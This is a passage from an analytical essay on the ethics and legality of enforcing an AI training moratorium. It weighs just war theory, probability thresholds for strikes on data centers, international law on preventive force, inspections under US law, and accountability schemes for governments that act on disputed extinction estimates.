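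Proportionality requires the harm done to be reasonable in relation to the harm prevented. Since the catastrophe is only probable, its harm has to be discounted by its probability. Treating a 5% chance as a certainty would repeat the mistake in the one percent doctrine. Even after the discount, the coalition would prevent an expected 200 million deaths and cause 300. Counting each death it caused a thousand times would raise that total only to 300,000.

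Proportionality is therefore a weak restraint when extinction is at stake and the target can't fight back, but a strong one if the host has nuclear weapons. In the earlier example, the expected toll of a war was 100 million deaths, and counting those deaths double would cancel the whole benefit of this strike.

### Engineers, cleaners and neighbors

Walzer's book is the most prominent statement of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls traditionalist just war theory, which broadly supports the existing laws of war. Revisionists deny that those laws are morally justified in themselves, but most would keep them for practical reasons. McMahan, a leading revisionist, asks what each individual has done to make killing them permissible.

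In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), Jeff McMahan calls people liable to be killed if they have acted in such a way that killing them would neither wrong them nor violate their rights. Liability differs from deserving to die, because there is no reason to kill a liable person if everyone can survive. In his view, people become liable when they are morally responsible, through an objectively unjustified act, for a threat of unjust harm to someone else.

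McMahan gives the example of a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through freak bad luck and will kill a pedestrian unless she blows it up. The driver is not to blame, but he chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk to others, so McMahan thinks it is fairer for him to die than for the pedestrian to die. McMahan contrasts him with a man whose cell phone a villain has secretly connected to a bomb. Pressing a button on the phone would kill someone, but the man could not have foreseen this, so he is not liable.

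Engineers who believe their work is safe have more in common with the driver. They have heard the warnings, and many people in their field share the concern. Otsuka describes a dignitary who tries to kill you because she reasonably but wrongly believes that you are an assassin. He considers her morally responsible for the threat but not blameworthy. So sincerity would not necessarily protect the engineers from liability. A noble purpose, such as curing disease, might not either. McMahan considers an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control, and he finds no principled way to distinguish her reason for driving from an ordinary one.

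But McMahan also argues that creating a risk is not enough to make someone liable. If one careful driver's car goes out of control and threatens another careful driver, only the first is liable, although both took the same risk by driving. On this account, the engineers are liable only if their project really would cause the catastrophe. If the analysts' 5% is right, there is a 95% chance that the engineers are not liable and that a strike would wrong them all. The coalition could not know before a strike whether they were liable, and might never find out.

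Cleaners are a hard case because their work helps keep the data center running. McMahan thinks a remote contribution can make someone liable, as with an official whose legal arguments enable others to torture. But he thinks a murderer's mother is not liable for having had a child, and he leaves open exactly which causal connections make someone responsible. A cleaner who would do the same job in a bank seems more like the mother. *Duty and Liability* (2012) objects that McMahan's responsibility condition is too restrictive. A broader condition might cover some of the technicians, but it is hard to see how any plausible version could cover the hospital patients.

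A strike that killed the data center's neighbors, who have contributed nothing to the threat, might still be permissible because their deaths would be a side effect. McMahan imagines a pilot in a just war who bombs a military facility on a border, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians in the neutral country next door. He thinks the pilot can be justified and still wrong the civilians, who are permitted to shoot him down to save themselves. By this reasoning, the neighbors could defend themselves even against a justified strike on the data center. Members of MIRI's proposed treaty would promise not to retaliate for a measured Protective Action, but a government can't give up its residents' right to defend their own lives.

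Almost any war raises this problem. McMahan notes in his *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"* that civilians almost inevitably die in war, and the philosopher Seth Lazar accepts that few if any of them are liable to be killed. Lazar's book *Sparing Civilians* defends the principle that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers (introduced in Frowe 2018, *Symposium on Seth Lazar's Sparing Civilians*). Anyone who thinks it is permissible to kill only people who are liable would have to reject nearly every war, including those that most people consider just. Anyone who rejects that view needs a further justification for killing innocent people.

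### Killing when the facts are uncertain

Liability depends on facts that the coalition does not know, and most deontologists have not explained what to do in that situation. Lazar's *In dubious battle* compares two answers. One applies the standard of criminal courts and forbids killing unless the facts that would justify it are beyond reasonable doubt. The other combines deontology with decision theory and weights the wrongness of an act by the probability that the act is wrong.

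If "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95% certainty, the first answer clearly rules out the strike. It would also rule out a strike on a site with a 90% chance of causing extinction, yet allow someone to kill an attacker to save one life if they were 95% sure of the threat. A fixed standard requires the same certainty however much is at stake. Lazar rejects this approach and endorses the decision-theoretic one.

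That approach differs from the threshold formula because it can give a wrongful killing much more weight than a death that the coalition fails to prevent. In the data center case, there is a 5% probability that the 40 engineers are liable, and nobody else is liable, so the expected number of wrongful killings is 298 out of 300. The strike is expected to save 200 million lives, which outweighs those killings unless one wrongful killing counts for more than about 670,000 deaths that the coalition fails to prevent.

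Few people would give it that much weight. Lazar has also argued that risk can make a killing worse, including the risk that the victim is not liable. Killing engineers who are 95% likely to be innocent would then be worse than killing engineers who are 5% likely to be innocent. This raises the weight, but probably not to hundreds of thousands. Someone who accepts the 5% estimate and Lazar's general approach will find it hard to reject the strike unless they can show that a milder measure might work, or they deny that enough saved lives can always outweigh a right.

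### When enough is at stake

Some deontologists hold that deliberately killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences. Threshold deontologists think that moral constraints apply only until enough is at stake. They might refuse to kill one innocent person to save five, but agree to do it to save a million.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If it were 1,000 lives, killing someone to save 999 people would be murder, but it would become permissible if one more person were in danger. Threshold deontologists can reply that many real distinctions have vague boundaries. A five-year-old is clearly a child, even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult.

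Walzer makes a similar exception for what he calls a supreme emergency, when a state may attack innocent people because it faces a danger that is both close and unusually horrifying. His example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the Second World War. He thinks the bombing may have been defensible in 1940 and 1941, when a Nazi victory seemed near and Britain had almost no other way to strike Germany, but not later, when the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting too and the danger had receded. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died in that later period.

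Human extinction is certainly horrifying enough to qualify, but it is much less clear whether a 5% chance of it does. Walzer did not demand certainty, since he described Britain's choice as a wager between a definite crime and an immeasurable evil. But Britain had far better evidence of the danger than a disputed forecast, because Germany had already conquered much of Europe. McMahan, too, writes of killing an innocent person to avert a "disaster that would otherwise occur", and at 5% the disaster from the data center probably would not occur.

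Suppose the threshold is a million lives. If expected lives count towards it, the strike easily meets it, since it would save 200 million in expectation. But a strike on a site with a 0.025% chance of causing a catastrophe would also meet it, so the constraint against killing would offer almost no protection to anyone who worked near a large computer.

The alternative is to require that the disaster be likely, say more than 50%. The strike on the data center would then be unjustified. But if 20 such sites each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would. A coalition that judged each site separately would spare them all and accept a probable catastrophe. If it attacked them all, it would kill about 6,000 people, and on average only one of the 20 sites would have caused a catastrophe.

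A position between these two seems more plausible. It would require both a large expected benefit and a substantial probability of disaster, though not necessarily one above 50%. The probability matters because, if it were low, the families of the 200 staff could complain that the coalition killed their relatives over something that would probably never have happened. That complaint weakens as the probability rises, and at 60% it would no longer be true. This reasoning doesn't set an exact threshold, but 5% looks too low, particularly when competent people dispute that estimate.

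Threatening to bomb data centers may be easier to defend than bombing them. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* notes that Walzer reluctantly approved of nuclear deterrence, although it depended on a threat to kill millions of noncombatants. Walzer reasoned that the threat was meant to ensure that nobody would carry it out. A coalition could defend its threat against data centers in the same way, but only if it expected the threat to work.

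### Inspections and sanctions

Inspections also affect people's rights, because inspectors enter private property, read confidential files and question employees who may fear losing their jobs. If the host country has not agreed, they violate its sovereignty too. But inspections don't kill the staff, and the coalition can compensate the owners if it was wrong. By ordinary moral standards, a search requires much less evidence than a killing. Health inspectors, for example, visit restaurants without suspecting the cook of anything, and few people think this wrongs the cook.

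*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the danger of extinction from AI as a threat to the human right to life, and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate the technology. This argument supports inspections better than military strikes, because inspections can protect the public without killing staff and nearby residents, who also have a right to life.

Sanctions vary much more. A country that refuses to sell AI chips is withholding its own goods, and foreign developers have at most a weak claim to them. A travel ban on the project's executives restricts people who chose to take part. McMahan's account fits such measures well because liability comes in degrees. Someone slightly responsible for a threat might be liable to lose money or a visa, but not their life.

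Broad sanctions are harder to justify because they hurt people who have no responsibility for the threat. The UN embargo on Iraq, which began in 1990, contributed to serious shortages of food and medicine. In 1999, UNICEF published survey results implying about half a million additional deaths of young children. Later research indicated that the Iraqi government had manipulated the data, so the true figure was probably far lower, but nobody doubts that civilians suffered. The philosopher Joy Gordon compared the sanctions to a siege, in which the weakest people go hungry first and the rulers last.

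An embargo can kill more people than a strike. Suppose broad sanctions on the country with the data center caused one extra death per 10,000 people each year. In a population of 30 million, that would be 3,000 extra deaths a year, ten times the toll of the strike. A coalition could not defend such an embargo as more humane than the strike just because it involved no bombing.

The host government would share the blame if it kept food for its army, but the children who went hungry would not have chosen that government or its AI project. A coalition can avoid most of this harm by sanctioning chips, money and officials while letting in food, medicine and parts for hospitals and water systems. Such sanctions could be reasonable at a 5% risk, since a company would lose some revenue and its engineers some time if the coalition were mistaken.

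## Would international and domestic law allow it?

Under current international law, a government may not bomb a data center in another country because the AI in training there might one day kill everyone. It may refuse to sell that country chips, and it may inspect data centers on its own territory. The legality of most measures in between depends on whether the target state or the UN Security Council has agreed to them.

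### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the "threat or use of force" by one state against another. A state can consent to a foreign military operation on its territory. Without consent, an attacker needs either Security Council authorization or a case of necessary and proportionate self-defense against an armed attack, according to D'Alessandra (2026) in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*. The state using force bears the burden of justification.

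The Charter's ban on threats makes deterrence legally difficult. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be illegal, a declared readiness to carry it out is illegal too. A coalition that announced it would bomb any unmonitored cluster could therefore break the Charter before using any force. Yudkowsky wants such an announcement made early so that nobody is surprised, but making the warning clearer would also make it easier to classify as a threat.

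### How early can self-defense begin?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state has to wait until the attack has begun. Many governments and lawyers accept an exception for an attack that is about to happen, and they usually trace it to the Caroline affair. In 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

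Some lawyers think Webster's test is too strict when one attack could destroy a country. Nicholas Tsagourias defends their view in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). On this view, a state may act at its "last window of opportunity", even if the attack is some way off. He cites the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem's list of factors, which includes the probability of an attack, its likely scale and the chance of stopping it later with less harm. He reports that the United States, Britain and Australia have adopted this approach.

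Bethlehem's list resembles the threshold formula, since a government has to consider both how likely a harm is and how large. Critics worry that the list can justify almost anything. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* recounts that the law professor Jack Goldsmith called one American version of it virtually equivalent to the Bush administration's doctrine of preemption, while Bethlehem insisted the two were very different. Even on the broad view, a government has to conclude that somebody is going to attack.

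### Osirak and Iran

In Resolution 487, adopted unanimously on June 19, 1981, the Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, an unfinished and potentially dangerous technology, as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It said that the raid threatened the whole system of nuclear safeguards and that Iraq was entitled to redress. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, the United States explained its vote for the resolution by saying that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or planned an attack, and that the capacity to destroy another state does not justify force against the state that has it. A data center that might produce a superintelligence is, at most, that kind of capacity. But the Council imposed no sanctions on Israel, so the resolution is stronger evidence that such a strike is illegal than that a state would be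 punished for it.

Tsagourias argued that Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran were lawful. He cited Iran's threats to destroy Israel, attacks by Iran and the groups it supports, and a warning from the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency that Iran could be months from a nuclear weapon. Other scholars called the strikes illegal. Tsagourias concedes that there is "no scientific method of proving imminence" and that governments often can't publish their intelligence.

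American officials offered several justifications for the larger campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States struck first because Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would have retaliated against American forces. In Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, Eliav Lieblich objects that this reasoning doubles the uncertainty, because the attacker has to predict what two states will do when the law is already ambivalent about predicting what one will do. He adds that the United States had helped plan the Israeli attack and could have stopped it.

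In April, the State Department's legal adviser argued instead that the United States, Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict that had never ended, so the United States did not have to show that a new attack was coming. His statement, reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), expressly does not rely on imminence. A critic replied in Just Security that the United States had still not shown that Iran had committed the armed attack that self-defense requires.

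Neither side's argument helps a coalition that wants to bomb an AI project in a country with which it is at peace, because there would be no earlier conflict to continue. The legal adviser argued in a footnote that a state need not wait until a nuclear missile is ready to launch, but he was writing about a "self-avowedly hostile actor", and AI developers usually do not declare themselves hostile.

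### Testing Article XII

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty permits attacks on AI projects inside and outside the coalition. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense against an armed attack. But neither training a model nor accidentally losing control of one is an armed attack. Legal scholars seem to have written little about using force against AI projects. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen come closest in *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War. They conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defense as a response.

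Corn and Jensen had ordinary strategic rivalry in mind, so advocates of Article XII could argue that the threat of extinction changes the answer. The International Court of Justice mentioned every state's "fundamental right" to survival in its 1996 opinion, but it was discussing which weapons a state may use in self-defense, not whether a state may act in self-defense when nobody has attacked it or plans to.

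The draft's claim over states that never joined has no better basis. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. A country outside the agreement that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP would not breach the agreement and might not breach any other rule of international law. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) argues that existing law poorly regulates peacetime military preparations that involve disruptive technologies. Lubin wants new law to fill this gap, but a coalition can't enforce that law before it exists.

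Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn from a treaty. The Security Council used it to impose sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the resolution bound North Korea because it was a member of the United Nations, and the Council acted under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of force. The precedent therefore supports seeking action through the Council rather than bypassing it.

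Members of the draft treaty also promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression. They can give up their own complaints, but they can't make an illegal attack legal. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's Charter duties prevail over its duties under any other treaty. The ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm, a rule that states can't set aside by agreement, and Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with such a norm. D'Alessandra notes that other states must not assist an act of aggression. If the coalition asked a member to open its airspace to bombers, that member might therefore have a legal duty to refuse, whatever it had promised in the draft treaty.

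Such duties can limit what an attacker can do. According to Just Security, Spain and, at least initially, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States during the 2026 war because they considered the war illegal and did not want to be complicit in it.

A government could argue for a new exception to the ban on using force, on the grounds that it was rescuing humanity rather than defending itself. The nearest existing idea is humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop another government from killing people on its territory. Most states consider this illegal without the Security Council's approval. Britain has taken a more permissive view, but in 2018 it still required convincing evidence generally accepted by the international community as a whole. A disputed estimate of a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe would not meet that standard.

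International law also has a plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation in order to avert a "grave and imminent peril". This fits AI better than self-defense does, since the peril need not be an attack. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril might count as imminent, but only if it was no less "certain and inevitable" for being distant. If the evidence of danger from AI became overwhelming, the plea might excuse breaking a trade agreement. It could not excuse an aggressive war, because necessity never excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression.

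### What states could agree among themselves

An agreement that binds only the states that join it needs no exception to the ban on the use of force, even if its terms are strict. Its members could ban large training runs, admit permanent inspectors, register every chip, and accept fines or the loss of their chips for cheating.

It is less clear whether a state can consent in advance to an attack on its own territory. The idea has a precedent in the African Union's founding treaty, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But lawyers disagree about whether an earlier government's consent is enough when the present government objects, as a cheating state's government almost certainly would.

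Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that avoid this difficulty. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large clusters, or members could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. Members could also put important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew from the agreement. If a state had freely agreed to this, shutting down its chips under those terms would be much easier to defend legally than bombing them. These methods would not work against a country that never joined and obtained its chips elsewhere.

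### What the Security Council could add

The UN Security Council can bind states that have not joined a treaty. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. No attack needs to have occurred. It can then order economic measures under Article 41 or authorize force under Article 42, and Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out its decisions. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so it could probably say the same of uncontrolled superintelligence.

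The Security Council could also make general rules. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it required all states to adopt laws barring terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every country to license large computing clusters and report its chips, whether or not it had joined a moratorium.

Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If the United States and China led the coalition, two of the five would already support it. The Council could also arrange enforcement in advance. Resolution 2231 (2015), which approved the Iran nuclear deal, provided that earlier UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so one permanent member could restore them with a veto. Britain, France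 and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed its validity.

States would be much more reluctant to accept automatic authorization for air strikes. Vague authorization is also dangerous, because states may later claim it covers a war the Security Council never approved. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by arguing that Iraq had broken the terms of an earlier ceasefire resolution. A resolution that permitted force against AI projects would need to specify who could act, against what, and when the permission ended.

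### Sanctions and sabotage

A country can stop selling its own chips without permission from the United Nations. In a 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in other states' affairs. Trade treaties can restrict embargoes, though they usually contain exceptions for national security. A Security Council order would remove most of these doubts, because it would oblige all UN members to take part and would override their trade agreements.

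The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the legal basis for many American financial sanctions. It lets a president impose them after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, but Congress did not specify how probable the threat has to be.

Sabotage is legally more doubtful. Corn and Jensen think that some cyber operations against a rival's AI development could fall below the level of force and remain lawful. But they also explain that states may not coerce one another over matters each is entitled to decide for itself. An operation meant to make a government give up its AI program looks coercive almost by definition. If it caused serious physical damage, it might also count as force. Many lawyers say the Stuxnet worm was a use of force, although no state has officially said so.

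### Inspections in other countries

International inspectors work mainly by consent. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but states that never joined have no such duty. Even a member can refuse an inspection. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and the agency could do little more than report the matter to the Security Council.

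Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, but it may protect unrelated secrets and take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. The convention also allows for the host's constitutional rules on searches. MIRI's draft treaty gives the host only 24 hours, and its article on inspections doesn't allow for constitutional rules. That omission could cause legal problems in the United States, where a treaty can't override the Constitution.

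### Inspections in the United States

American law already permits very intrusive inspections of private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, keeps two resident inspectors at each plant, as Scher and colleagues point out. Slaughterhouses can't operate unless federal inspectors are present. Congress could probably impose similar conditions on large AI clusters, and a company that refused them would lose its license.

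The main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. Police ordinarily need a warrant based on probable cause to search a data center for evidence of a crime. For routine safety inspections, the Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that inspectors whom an owner turns away also need a warrant, but they can get one by showing that they are following a reasonable inspection plan, even if they don't suspect the particular building. In the earlier example, a regulator's plan could cover all 1,000 server rooms, even though only five were breaking the limit.

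The US Supreme Court lets inspectors enter some closely regulated businesses without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it named only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Data centers might not qualify either. Needing a warrant would be a modest obstacle, since a judge can approve an inspection plan quickly.

A challenge inspection, made at another country's request, would be harder to authorize. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it allowed an administrative warrant for routine inspections if the owner refused consent, but it required a criminal warrant for challenge inspections. If Congress did the same for AI, the government would need to show a judge probable cause within the 24 hours the draft treaty allows. If China had requested the inspection, it might have to reveal how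 it knew about the site, or the judge might refuse the warrant.

Restrictions on research raise a separate question about free speech. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it is created. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Nobody knows whether the Court would accept a similar secrecy rule for AI algorithms.

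American law places weaker limits than one might expect on a president who wants to bomb a foreign data center. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end unauthorized hostilities after 60 days. But D'Alessandra explains that administrations of both parties have claimed a broad power to use force in the national interest without asking Congress, and a single air strike would be over long before the 60-day limit.

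### Legal standards are not numbers

Lawyers often have to decide whether something is likely enough to justify an intrusion. None of their standards sets a threshold probability.

| Standard | What it permits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| "Imminent" armed attack | Force in self-defense, if the state accepts the anticipatory exception | An attack about to happen or, on the broader view, a last chance to stop one |
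| "Threat to the peace" | Sanctions or force through the Security Council | Nine votes and no veto |
| "Credible evidence" | A Protective Action under the draft treaty | No definition |
| "Credible information" | A challenge inspection under the draft treaty | No definition, but both the United States and China must approve |
| "Unusual and extraordinary threat" | American emergency sanctions | A declaration by the president |
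| "Probable cause" | A criminal search in the United States | A "fair probability" of finding evidence |
| Reasonable inspection plan | An administrative search in the United States | No suspicion of the particular site |

The Supreme Court has refused to set a numerical threshold for probable cause. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it and arrested all three. If only one of them owned the drugs, the chance that it was any particular man would have been about a third. The Court upheld the arrest but called the standard "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". It is therefore uncertain whether a one-in-five chance that a server room was being used illegally would be enough for a criminal warrant.

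International judges have required stronger evidence when a state has used force. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States defended its attacks on Iranian platforms partly by arguing that Iran had laid a mine that damaged an American warship. The International Court of Justice found the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim of self-defense. Evidence about what an unfinished AI will do is likely to be much weaker than evidence about who laid a mine that has already exploded.

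Vague standards let a judge consider facts that no formula anticipated, but they also let a government avoid saying how sure it is, and of what. Under the draft treaty, for example, evidence that a site broke the training limit can substitute for evidence that it is dangerous. A regulator can publish a number alongside a legal standard written in words. American law, for instance, requires "adequate protection" of the public from reactors, and in 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a numerical goal for guidance. Under that goal, an accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face.

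Domestic law usually requires more evidence for a more serious intrusion, up to proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction. MIRI's draft instead uses almost the same words for the evidence needed to inspect a data center and to bomb it, and it requires advance approval only for the inspection.

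## Who should decide that the risk is high enough?

A government that bombs a data center under MIRI's draft treaty decides for itself whether the attack is justified, whereas a judge who approves a search of one has nothing to gain from the search. A country that defends itself against an invasion also decides for itself at first, but everyone can see afterwards that the invasion happened, while no one can confirm afterwards that a data center had a 20% chance of ending the world.

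That makes the probability easy to abuse. In the earlier example of a suspected site, the strike passed the test because the coalition put the chance that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe at 20%. It would have failed at 10%. Serious researchers give both estimates. A government that believed the lower figure but wanted to cripple a competitor could announce the higher one, and nobody could show that it was lying.

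Honest governments can also misjudge the risk. Officials whose country would lose wealth and influence if a rival got ahead may find frightening forecasts about the rival's project more convincing than the same forecasts about their own.

### One government, two or fifteen

A single government can act within hours and keep its sources secret. It is also the judge most open to abuse, and because of the unilateralist's curse, the most alarmed government would decide for everyone. Speed is a weaker justification than it seems, because a three-month training run usually leaves time to get an outside judgment, unless the government discovers the run in its last week.

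The draft treaty's US-Chinese Executive Council is a somewhat better judge of projects in other countries. Neither rival is likely to approve an attack that helps only the other, so their agreement that a project was dangerous would be some evidence that they sincerely feared it. But they would share an interest in keeping everyone else behind, and each could block a finding against itself.

The treaty's technical body depends on the Council. The Council appoints its director, can recall the director at any time and decides its budget, and either country can veto its decisions. The Council can invite other members to join its discussions and show them secret evidence, but Scher and colleagues give these guests no vote.

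In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, the political scientist Robert Keohane writes that those who hold the powerful to account need both information and the ability to impose a penalty. The draft treaty provides some of the information, since it requires an attacker to publish its reasons. But a small member that disbelieved the reasons given by the United States or China could do little except leave the treaty, and it would then lose access to AI chips.

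Far more countries accept the authority of the UN Security Council, and states without an AI industry can win seats on it. But it conducts its most important negotiations in secret, no court routinely reviews its decisions, and a permanent member can veto action against its own projects. It can also fail to act when it should, as it did during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

The veto has a purpose, though. I. L. Claude compared it to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because he thought it was safer for the Security Council to be unable to act when the great powers disagree sharply (cited in Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, *The Preventive Use of Force*, 2004). If China objected to a strike on one of its allies, a blocked resolution might prevent a nuclear war, but it might also let a dangerous project finish.

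### Making governments answer for their claims

Buchanan and Keohane wanted to avoid both reckless attacks and reckless vetoes. They wrote after the invasion of Iraq, and they argue that preventive force can be justified only under rules that hold governments responsible for what they said beforehand. Their scheme has five parts:

1. A state that wants to attack signs a contract with a diverse group of other states, which sets the conditions for authorization.
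2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to an impartial review.
3. If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.
4. After an attack, the reviewers examine whether each side's statements were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
5. Depending on the findings, the states that attacked or the states that opposed them face penalties.

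They also consider how a powerful state might escape the penalties. It could refuse to pay compensation, so they suggest that it deposit the money beforehand, as the 1981 agreements that ended the US-Iran hostage crisis provided. A permanent member of the Security Council might veto the review, so the Council could decide in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, which would exempt them from the veto. MIRI's draft has no such protection.

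The scheme fits Iraq well, because the American government had said that certain weapons existed and searchers could look for them. It fits AI less well. If a strike succeeds, no superintelligence appears. The attacker will say that it saved the world, and its critics will say that there was never any danger. Reviewers could check some of the attacker's claims but not others:

| Claim about the suspected site | What reviewers could learn after a successful strike |
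|---|---|
| It was doing what the coalition suspected | A good deal, if enough chips, records and witnesses survived |
| It would have built superintelligence where nobody else did | How far the project had got, and how close its competitors were |
| That superintelligence would have caused a catastrophe | Almost nothing |
| The strike would stop the project | Whether the project restarted in the following years |

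A claim about the third line could almost never be "proved false", so reviewers would have to ask whether the government reported its analysts' estimate honestly, disclosed their disagreements and had reasonable grounds for the figure. This review would catch a government whose analysts wrote 10% while its president announced 20%, but not one that chose its analysts for their pessimism.

Inspections offer a better test of a government's judgment, though no similar test is possible for predictions of extinction. Suppose a coalition says that each of 20 sites has a 60% chance of breaking the limit. If its estimates are accurate, about 12 sites should be in violation. If inspectors found only four, other governments would have good reason to distrust the coalition's next accusation, because accurate estimates would produce a result that low only about 3 times in 10,000.

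A deposit would also discourage bluffing about facts that reviewers can check. Suppose an attacker loses a $50 billion deposit if the site turns out to have obeyed the limit. A government that is 90% sure the site broke the limit expects to lose $5 billion, while one that is 20% sure expects to lose $40 billion. The deposit would not stop a government from attacking a real violation for selfish reasons, and a very rich state might accept the loss.

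Penalizing the opponents of an attack is even harder, because if they block a strike and everyone dies, no one will be left to impose the penalty. Reviewers could hold them responsible only after a smaller disaster or a narrow escape, so the penalties would fall mostly on attackers. Even then, a fine would hardly deter a government convinced that everyone was about to die.

A state that justifies war with false claims already loses credibility, even without formal penalties. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that after Iraq, an American or international consensus for another preventive war would be "close to impossible" to achieve. The United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026 anyway, so lost credibility doesn't necessarily stop a powerful state, but it can make a war more expensive. According to Buchanan and Keohane, other countries paid about 80% of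 the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion.

The coalition of democracies is the weakest part of the scheme for enforcing an AI moratorium. It would exclude China, whose cooperation the draft treaty needs most. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became skeptical of such coalitions, partly because Russia and China might see one as a military alliance against them.

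### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

The power to stop AI projects could also be abused at home. Officials who track chips, read training records and question researchers could use the same powers against political opponents. A moratorium would need more surveillance if more people were able to build a superintelligence.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known version of this problem. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but he hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys civilization. If ordinary individuals could use it, governments would need extremely effective preventive policing to stop every one of them. If the danger came from rival states, policing within each country would not be enough, and the world would need a way to make governments cooperate.

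Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send data to software, which alerts officers to suspicious behavior. He also imagines governments imprisoning people when unreliable signs suggest more than a 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. At exactly 1%, a government would imprison 99 harmless people for every would-be attacker. He thinks the public might accept a ratio like that after losing a few cities.

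He does not recommend this outright, and told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper describes what would protect civilization against such technologies in general. He considers that one reason for surveillance and global governance, to weigh against the danger of tyranny. The reason becomes stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable, just as the case for enforcement against AI strengthens with the probability of catastrophe.

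At present, AI is closer to Bostrom's problem of rival states, because few organizations own enough chips to train a frontier model. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the treaty would monitor almost no households. Haldar's *AI doomers will doom us* exaggerates what the treaty would need in its early years by claiming that enforcement would require governments to monitor all computation and end encryption. Haldar more plausibly warns that an agency created to stop one dangerous technology may later claim authority over others.

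Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, explains why the surveillance might have to grow. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train a dangerous model. Any country that breaks the pause might become enormously rich, and governments can't stop even small countries from becoming tax havens. He concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades might plausibly require a global police state, although he admits this is uncertain.

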